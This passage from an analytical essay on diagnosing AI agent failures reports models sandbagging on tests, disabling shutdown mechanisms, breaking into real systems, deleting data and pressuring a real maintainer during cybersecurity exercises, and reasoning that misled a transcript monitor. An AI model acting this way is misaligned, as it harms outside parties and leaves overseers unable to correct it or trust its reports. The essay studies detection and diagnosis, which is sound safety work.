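To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, which probably made its estimates more extreme. In the first phase, it classified only Oak correctly and declared Cedar the only model fit for release. In the second phase, it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its mind about Oak, so it ended with two out of five correct, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

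Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, because the red team had trained it to make the mistakes a weaker model makes. It also cast suspicion on the benign models. An automated reader flagged Baobab for scoring almost exactly 50% on a science test, and Yew looked suspicious because it scored lower than the blue team expected for its apparent size. Prompting was no more helpful, because some prompts raised benign models' scores at least as much as Cedar's, and the blue team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an innocent one.

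### Probes as sandbagging detectors

The blue team's best evidence in the first phase came from probes. The team trained them to distinguish a model's internal states when it played an honest character from its states when it played a dishonest one, then ran them on the tests. The probes' scores for Cedar were high on many tests, and later analysis confirmed that they were lower when the researchers supplied Cedar's password.

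The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and had reason to doubt them. Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. The team found that the probes for Oak did not work, because the scores did not rise when it prompted Oak to sandbag. After the game, the researchers trained new probes specifically on sandbagging, and these did about as well as the first set.

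Probes are generally hard to calibrate. To know what score a probe gives an honest model, a tester needs samples that closely resemble the test and on which the model is certainly not sandbagging. But the closer the resemblance, the less certain the tester can be that the model isn't sandbagging on them too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* adds, in its review of earlier work, that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

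The researchers also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the underperformance more than the underlying ability. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it where a model was not. This difference is too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team trained every model except Yew on a single correct solution to a task from the test, repeated many times. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, but the researchers did it afterwards and Oak's score rose by 35 points. Training Oak on other kinds of task had not helped, so a tester who wants to restore a selectively hidden ability needs an example from the kind of task where the model hides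 it.

The same training sometimes improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, and the weak comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. The blue team also kept whichever version of a trained model gained the most on the test, which inflates the measured gain by chance.

Leaving luck aside, the gain G from training has two parts:

G = S + U,

where S is the performance that the model was deliberately withholding and U is the ordinary improvement that any model might show. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so about 22 of the 35 points were ordinary improvement. To remove sandbagging, a tester needs only a final score close to what the model can really do, and an ordinary improvement is welcome. To detect sandbagging, the tester has to know S, but training reveals only the sum, and U varies between models and tasks.

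If one worked example raises the billing agent's score from 40% to 80%, the company has an agent that works, whatever caused the earlier failures. The researchers therefore recommend that developers train models on the test tasks when evaluating dangerous capabilities. They still want better ways to detect deliberate underperformance, partly to find out whether it happens at all.

Training cannot always remove sandbagging. Open-ended research tasks may have no correct solution to train on, and a model that deliberately never succeeds during reinforcement learning would keep its ability hidden. A model might also perform well whenever it thinks it is in training and hold back elsewhere.

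The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when to hold back might reveal that it was doing so, or it might adapt to the testers' methods. Cedar and Oak also came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. The study used one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, which is too few to estimate error rates. In the trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model, so the outcome also depended on how hard the red team worked.

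### Are human motives the right explanation?

One objection to this research is that it reads human motives into models. People fear death and sometimes pretend to be weak, and models have learned from a great deal of human writing about both. A model threatened with deletion in a test may respond as people do in that writing without wanting anything. Investigators who expect scheming may also find it where there is none. The automated reader in the auditing game described Baobab as "maintaining plausible deniability" when the model was simply getting science questions wrong. Cacioli warns that even a score below chance may have other explanations, such as obedience to an instruction.

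Some evidence supports the critics. Before building their own examples, Haroen and colleagues looked for models that hide misaligned behaviour in response to signs of a test. They tried 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios with threats such as decommissioning, and none did this reliably. Most either declined to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging the test.

Researchers can test for sandbagging without a theory of the model's feelings. They can give the model the same questions under opposite threats, one against high scores and one against low scores, as Chaudhary did. If the scores differ by much more than chance would explain, the stated consequences affect the result, and the lower score understates what the model can do.

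That reply is sound about the score, but it doesn't justify stronger claims, such as that a model has a lasting wish to survive. To support such a claim, researchers would have to show that the same aim guides the model in many different situations, including some that don't resemble a story about a threatened machine. The o3 result doesn't settle whether the model was protecting itself or playing a part. Either way, a tester who trusted the failing score would have underestimated the model's knowledge of chemistry.

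## Harmful behaviour in tests: misinformed or misaligned?

Suppose the billing agent deletes the records of 400 customers while trying out a fix. Its instructions said the database was a practice copy, but somebody had connected the agent to the live database. A tester has to decide whether the agent was misinformed or is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developers and users intend.

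### Correcting the information

The obvious test is to correct the false statement and rerun the task with everything else unchanged. An agent might delete records in 80% of runs when told that the database is a copy. If it deletes none when told that the database is live, the deletions depended on the false statement. If it still deletes records in 80% of runs, and says when asked that the database is live, the false belief can't be the main cause. The agent has to be asked because it would also keep deleting if it had overlooked the correction.

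The correction has to state a fact, such as "This database is live", which changes what the agent believes. An order such as "Do not delete anything" might also stop an agent that knew the records were real and didn't care, if it obeys direct orders.

Even if the agent stops when it learns the facts, it may have had good reason to know them already. Suppose its instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that the database is a copy. It then sees three independent signs, such as a new order arriving, that are each ten times as likely in a live database. The odds are now 1,000 to 99 that the database is live, a probability of 91%. If the agent still calls it a copy, it has reasoned badly, though the mistake would have been innocent had it never seen the signs. An agent can also be reckless when its beliefs are reasonable. Even a 10% chance of destroying real records is a good reason to check, so a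 careful agent would have stopped much earlier.

### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

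The models had two instructions that could conflict, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, so resistance that looks like self-preservation may have come from confusion over which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to achieve what it took to be the main goal. Gemini stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

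Palisade's researchers replied that they had never blamed a survival drive and also thought the models were trying to finish their task. But they disagreed about how much the clarification helps. In their own trials, some prompts said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Ambiguity is therefore a better explanation for Gemini than for those models.

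Other critics doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous, since a student told to hand over the pen if somebody comes for it would not hide it to finish a quiz. The clarification was also partly an order, so a model with a weak preference for staying on might have obeyed it. The Gemini result rules out a drive strong enough to override a clear order in this setting, but not a weaker one. Testers could learn more by shutting the machine down after the last problem, when a model trying only to finish the problems would have no reason to resist.

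### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The same question arose in 2026 about much more serious conduct. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a secret piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

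Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what the models did:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it then broke into an outside party's machine.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name. It copied user data and deleted records.
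- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated system, but stopped after recognising a real company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security firm's database.

In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and regretted treating Claude's statements as proof of its beliefs. Its researchers had since edited the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from chosen points. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the responses of the outside systems.

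Opus 4.7 knew that the company it was targeting was real but thought it had permission. When asked at various points, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that its own actions were authorised. The table shows how often it then acted against the company.

| Added to the transcript | Continued | Of which more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
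| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, which makes sense because the model already believed it was. Correcting the model's belief about permission did make a difference, but its mistake was hardly innocent. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted.

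The internal model did investigate at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy shown the same items one at a time interpreted 66% that way. When reruns contained only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked. In another experiment, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the test had broken, and it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. That option might therefore have prevented the incident.

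### Motivated reasoning in Mythos 5

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. A fresh copy of the model judged 79% of the evidence from the incident to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, also called motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

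The comparison exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while Mythos 5 said nothing about the issue in 27% of its actions. The copies also hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to doubt that a system was real. But the statement can't fully explain the bias. It was false, so Mythos 5 should have given it less weight as contrary evidence accumulated. Instead, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often as the run went on.

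The reruns tested whether Mythos 5 would act differently if it thought the internet was real. Just before it committed to publishing the software, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went beyond the test's boundaries in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When a line of output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

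One explanation for both results is that Mythos 5 stops only if it thinks the probability of a real target is above some threshold. The certificates would have raised the probability but left it below the threshold, and the blunt statement would have raised it above. When strangers might get hurt, a careful agent would stop at a probability of a few percent at most. Mythos 5 acted as if its threshold was close to 100%. If this explanation is right, its false belief contributed to the harm, but so did its willingness to risk hurting people.

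A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a plan because it has already begun it.

Mythos 5's stated beliefs also depended on its audience. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when told that the operators would not read them. Tools that translate the model's internal states into text gave some evidence that it privately recognised the internet as real. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak because the tools can produce made-up content.

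The model's written reasoning could mislead a monitor, as it had misled Anthropic in July. One of the company's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, it flagged about half.

### Why Anthropic named both causes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These explanations are compatible, since closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, and more careful models would have done much less damage with it open. Anthropic also accepts that telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

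The company now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the old wording is false and gives the model a reason to think that what it sees is fake, while the new instruction still applies. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, since models look for other routes when the intended one fails.

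Besides changing the information, researchers can look for a bad disposition by keeping the information the same and changing the model. Anthropic's researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. They compared it with the finished Mythos 5 on twelve simulated scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The version with the extra training averaged about 2.8 and the finished model 4.1. Both faced the same scenarios, so misinformation can't explain the difference. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

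### The British test

In its July 2026 test, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, and nobody told them that they didn't have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

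The models lacked some information. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told them to avoid the internet, and that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave AISI's answer in October.

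When a long run no longer fits into the model's context, the software writes a summary of it. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses, or asked it about the maintainer.

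With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25. The facts it could state had no visible effect on its conduct, but an order usually worked, which is what one would expect from a bad disposition.

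A milder explanation is that a model busy with a long task may not think about the maintainer, whereas a direct question draws attention to that person. Of the seven models in the main comparison, Opus 5.5 never attacked. The others reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Failing to think about the victim is still a fault, but a different one from knowing about the victim and not caring.

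Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a planted character. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or planted, and it shouldn't change the odds. Another argument was that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. This assumes what it is meant to prove.

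All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, but a habit of assuming that everything is a simulation would produce the same one-sided errors without any motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulations and that its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion when unsure. Testers could distinguish habit from motivated reasoning with a task that the model can finish only if its surroundings are real. A model following a habit would still call them simulated, while a model engaged in motivated reasoning would make bad arguments that they are real.

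### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

AISI and Anthropic agree about motivated reasoning, and they agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack uninvolved outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer Claude models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't say whether they have become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Anthropic's September assessment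 suggests that changes in training are responsible for the lower rates, and the experiment with extra training tasks supports this. However, that experiment also used simulated scenarios, so a better score could partly reflect better recognition of tests.

A low rate of harmful behaviour can also come from a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles rather than the harm.

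AISI and Anthropic also differ in emphasis on what misconduct in a simulation proves. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, models did serious harm only when they had correctly called at least part of the situation fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, while AISI recommends still treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment. AISI's position seems stronger after these incidents, because Mythos 5 also excused its conduct by calling the situation fake when it was real. That position is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and may behave differently when it treats them as real.

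### Erratic and consistent errors

Harmful conduct might also come from neither false information nor a settled aim. A model may just be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues separate the two by running a model many times on the same task. If y is the result of a run and t the right result, the average squared error splits into

E[(y − t)²] = (E[y] − t)² + Var(y).

The first term, the squared bias, measures consistent error, and the second, the variance, measures how much the runs differ. Incoherence is the variance as a share of the total. Suppose the correct refund is $20. An agent that always pays $25 has a squared error of 25 and an incoherence of 0. An agent that pays $15 half the time and $25 the other half has the same squared error, but an incoherence of 1.

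Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, and that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments but not all. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure can be evidence against a fixed aim, since an agent that wanted to overpay customers wouldn't underpay them half the time. But it can't establish an aim, because an agent with an outdated refund policy will also pay $25 every time, and correcting the policy would fix the error. High variance doesn't rule out an aim either, because a model may pursue the same goal by different means, or do harm only when it can't reach the goal honestly.

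How consistent the behaviour looks also depends on where the runs begin. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs, but it continued in all 25 runs that began with the attack already under way. It is also hard to predict whether the internal research model would stop in a longer run. When Anthropic's researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions if each group of ten were an independent chance to stop, but it might never stop if the same reasoning kept it going each time.

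Testers also have to choose which result to measure. The same model attacked outsiders in some runs but not in others. Anthropic found that in all four of its incidents, the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, apart from some attempts to abandon it. A measure of harm could make a model look erratic even if it was consistently trying to finish its task.

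## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

Each test described so far separates some causes of failure but not others, so testers have to run several and compare the results. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. If the agent fails, it may not understand that a hidden object still exists, it may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or it may be unable to find its way there. But if it does well on separate tests of memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't understand that the hidden object still exists.

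They built this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to 68 agents from a competition in a simulated 3D arena. The model used each agent's results on 69 tasks to estimate how well the agent could see and navigate, whether it favoured the left or the right, and how erratic it was. Agents with middling scores sometimes had noticeably different strengths. The method works only if the tasks vary enough to rule out other explanations, and researchers must decide beforehand which abilities matter.

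### An invented example

Suppose the billing agent passes 40% of its tasks, and testers want to know why it fails the rest. They assume for simplicity that all the failures have the same cause. They then run three tests, with these results:

- Giving the agent all the relevant information does not help.
- Training it on a few worked examples helps greatly.
- Warning it that a high score will bring restrictions lowers its score.

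The table shows how likely the testers thought each cause was before the tests, and how likely each result would be if that cause were correct. All the numbers are invented.

| Cause | Prior probability | Information does not help | Training helps greatly | Warning lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Missing capability | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
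| Poor elicitation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Disposition to hold back | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Bayes' theorem combines these numbers. For each cause, the testers multiply the prior probability by the probability of every result so far, then divide by the sum of these products over all four causes:

P(cause | results) = P(cause) × P(result 1 | cause) × P(result 2 | cause) × … / sum.

After the information and training tests, the product for poor elicitation is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The four products add up to 0.2375, so the probability of poor elicitation is 54%.

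| Cause | Before testing | After information | After training | After warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 30% | 5% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Missing capability | 40% | 56% | 15% | 3% |
| Poor elicitation | 20% | 25% | 54% | 20% |
| Disposition to hold back | 10% | 14% | 30% | 77% |

The improvement after training makes missing capability much less likely. That improvement is equally likely under poor elicitation and a disposition to hold back, so the odds between those two stay at 16 to 9 in favour of poor elicitation. The warning lowered the score, which is seven times as likely when the agent is holding back as when it was poorly elicited, so the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of disposition. If the warning had made no difference, the probability of a disposition to hold back would have dropped to about 13%, still higher than the 10% it started at.

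The answer depends heavily on the prior probabilities. If the testers had given disposition a prior of 1% and raised the others in proportion, the same three results would have brought it to only 24%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the results are independent once the cause is known. Five rewordings of the same warning don't count as five independent tests, since an agent that misreads one as an instruction to fail will probably misread the others. Researchers could replace some of the guesses with measurements by running the tests on many models whose problem they already know, such as password-locked models, and counting how often each result occurs.

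A more basic problem is that the original test contained no warning, so the agent may be willing to hold back when it expects restrictions and still have failed the original tasks because of the step limit. When Haroen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the warning, and only wrong answers that a second model judged deliberate after reading the full transcript. This measures the tendency well but leaves out every question the model failed without the warning. To connect the tendency to those failures, testers could convincingly assure the agent that its score has no consequences, then see whether it passes tasks it failed before.

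### Causes that depend on each other

The example assumed a single cause, but an agent can have several problems at once. Suppose another billing agent lacks the refund policy and also has too few steps. It passes this share of its tasks:

| | 20 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 10% | 20% |
| With the policy | 15% | 70% |

With the policy but only 20 steps, the agent usually runs out of steps before it can apply the rule. With 60 steps but no policy, it usually finishes a fix for the wrong rule. Supplying the policy adds 5 points if the testers do it first and 50 points if they raise the step limit first. The extra steps add 10 points if they come first and 55 if the policy does. The number of points lost to the missing policy therefore depends on what else was in place.

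One solution is to average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, which gives the policy 27.5 points and the extra steps 32.5. With this average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, the contributions add up to the full gain of 60 points, and neither cause gets more credit just because the testers dealt with it first.

But the averages don't show what to fix. Another agent might score 10% at first, 37.5% with the policy, 42.5% with more steps and 70% with both. Its averages would also be 27.5 and 32.5, yet either fix alone would give it about half of the gain, while either alone gives the original agent very little. The averages also depend on how the testers list the causes. If the original agent's better setup consisted of more steps and a debugging tool, each useless without the other, and the testers counted them separately, the policy, the steps and the tool would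 get 20 points each. The policy's share would fall from 27.5 to 20, although nothing about the agent had changed.

Dependent causes can also make the Bayesian calculation wrong. A tester who gave this agent only the policy would see a gain of 5 points and nearly rule out missing information. It is safer to apply all the plausible fixes together, then remove each one while keeping the others. Here the score would fall from 70% to 20% without the policy and to 15% without the extra steps, which shows that the agent needs both.

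One failure can also hide another. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,443 tasks with text and images by whether a model mainly has to find evidence, apply new information or learn a new rule. The paper points out that failing to find the evidence can keep a model from reaching the later stages. If a model misreads the net income in a financial report, for example, testers don't learn whether it could have used the right figure correctly. If the model still fails after they fix the misreading, they may have fixed a real problem but not the only one.

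### Finding the cause in a transcript

Rerunning an agent under many conditions is expensive, so researchers have tried using a language model to find the cause from the transcript of the failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called Who&When to test this. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for instance one that browses the web and another that writes code. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

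The annotators spent more than 84 hours on the work and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. When a browsing agent did not find a fact, they had to visit the websites to check whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Those results came mostly from GPT-4o, and newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which average 29. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so the best and worst models differed by four runs on that set.

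Attribution is more useful for collections of runs than for single runs. On one system in Who&When, all three methods Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Testers could base the prior probabilities in a Bayesian diagnosis on counts of the failures attributed to each component, as long as whoever attributes the failures doesn't consistently blame the same component by mistake.

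Who&When labels show where a run went wrong, but testers also need to know what kind of mistake it was. The MAST taxonomy sorts failures into 14 types, such as stopping too early or checking a result incorrectly. During its development, three people independently labelled 15 runs, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs from ITBench, in which agents investigate faults in computer systems. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper reports no figure for agreement with human labels on these runs.

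A failure type can appear in a failed run without having caused the failure. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, which makes sense because someone repairing a system often has to check the same reading again. Sebin and colleagues therefore compare failed runs with successful ones to find which types are fatal. The approach is sensible, but they list incorrect checking as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

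MAST's failure types also describe behaviour rather than its cause. An agent that stops too early may have reached a limit, been unable to tell that the work was unfinished, or decided not to continue.

### Was the information really missing?

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to diagnosing causes. Its tool, AgentScope, turns a transcript into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, has a language model check the graph for ten types of failure, and then selects the failure that best explains the outcome. Two of the types concern information. When an agent says that something it needs is missing, AgentScope searches the earlier context for it and records "insufficient context" if the information is absent or "context miss" if it was there.

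This check is useful, but the search may not run if an agent guesses the refund rule without reporting that anything is missing. The search also covers only the agent's context, so if the policy was in a file that the agent never opened, the tool could still record "insufficient context".

To measure accuracy, Bi and colleagues created 303 failed runs by inserting failures of known types into successful ones. They compared AgentScope with a language model that received the whole transcript and the list of failure types.

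| | Failure type correct | Failed step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 18–21% | 2–4% |
| AgentScope | 42–46% | 28–31% |

The ranges cover GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with and without the correct answer to the original task. An answer counts as correct if any of the predicted types is right, which favours a tool that names several. The labels come from the inserted failures, which people then checked by hand, so there is no separate measure of how often human readers would agree on the cause. On Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, AgentScope did no better with GPT-5.1 than the best simple method.

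Another limit is that the test was built from successful runs. The agents had already completed every task, so none of the failures came from a missing ability. The results show how well AgentScope finds a missing fact or a skipped instruction, but not whether it can detect that an agent was unable to do the task.

### Why attribution scores are low

A model that attributes a failure wrongly may lack information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and settings. Their main method found the decisive step in 17% of runs when given only the outputs, 30% when given the full record, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the system. A reader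 who can see the inputs can check whether an agent reasoned badly or never received a fact that an earlier agent should have passed on.

Some of the problem may also be elicitation. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to find the decisive faulty step from the internal states of small models. On short runs, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step 14% of the time with the best prompt, while the probe found it 48% of the time. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, the model named the right step 30% of the time. The probe learned from labelled failures, so some of its advantage may come from patterns such as where mistakes usually occur. But the model's improvement is harder to explain if it had no relevant information to express.

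Some failures may also have no single correct diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine 289 runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% by just one. For example, one analyst might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code.

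In and colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier studies made models look bad by allowing only one answer. Every model did beat chance when they compared its ranking of the suspect steps with the experts' ranking. But on the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing scores 0.13, so the model could still be making many errors. Some of the disagreement may also come from experts overlooking mistakes.

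Experts who agree on what happened can still disagree about which step caused the failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the invention, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, since the run could still have recovered until then. AgentScope defines it as the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, which might be either. As with the policy and the step limit, correcting either mistake would have changed the result, so which one counts as the cause depends on the convention used.

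### What each kind of access leaves open

How far a tester can narrow down the causes depends on their access to the model. The four causes form six pairs. In the table, each kind of access includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What it can often separate | Pairs that can remain indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a finished test | Disposition from the other causes, but only if the score is far below chance | All six |
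| Answers to new prompts | Missing information from the other causes | Capability and elicitation; capability and disposition; elicitation and disposition |
| Full transcripts, including inputs | Cases where the agent hit a limit or wrote that it was holding back | The same three pairs when the transcript shows only ordinary mistakes |
| Weights, with permission to train | Missing capability from the other causes, if very little training restores the score | Elicitation and disposition; capability and elicitation if the training may have taught the ability |

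Answers alone can show where a model is weak. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into groups of similar questions on which models behave differently. On one reading test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 0.7 points apart overall, but GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse on questions that required computing with large numbers. It might have lost some ability or started answering without working through the steps, and the scores fit both explanations.

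Answers are even less help when a failure looks like a normal response. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75% of the failures in its tests of multi-agent systems produced no error message, only a plausible but unusable answer. Language models given only the final response and the correct answer classified the same failures differently. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test meant to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only the sequence of scores. The test relies on a mathematical model of how a sandbagging agent would behave, so it could miss an agent that followed a different strategy.

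A tester who can write new prompts can supply missing information or warn the agent about restrictions. A clear reaction to the warning is evidence of a disposition, but the lack of a reaction proves little if the agent doubts the warning. Making the warning credible may require access to the model's weights.

Full transcripts help most when the failure is visible in them, as when a run stops at step 20 with the fix half finished, and less when a model imitates honest mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that language models given whole transcripts sometimes recognised broad kinds of failure but struggled to judge whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake.

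The testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* moved down this table as their game went on. But as in the billing example, they could not tell from training whether the cause was poor elicitation or a disposition to hold back, because both predict a large improvement. Outside testers of commercial models rarely get to train a model, although a developer could let them do so on its own servers without handing over the weights.

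## What a wrong diagnosis does to a safety case

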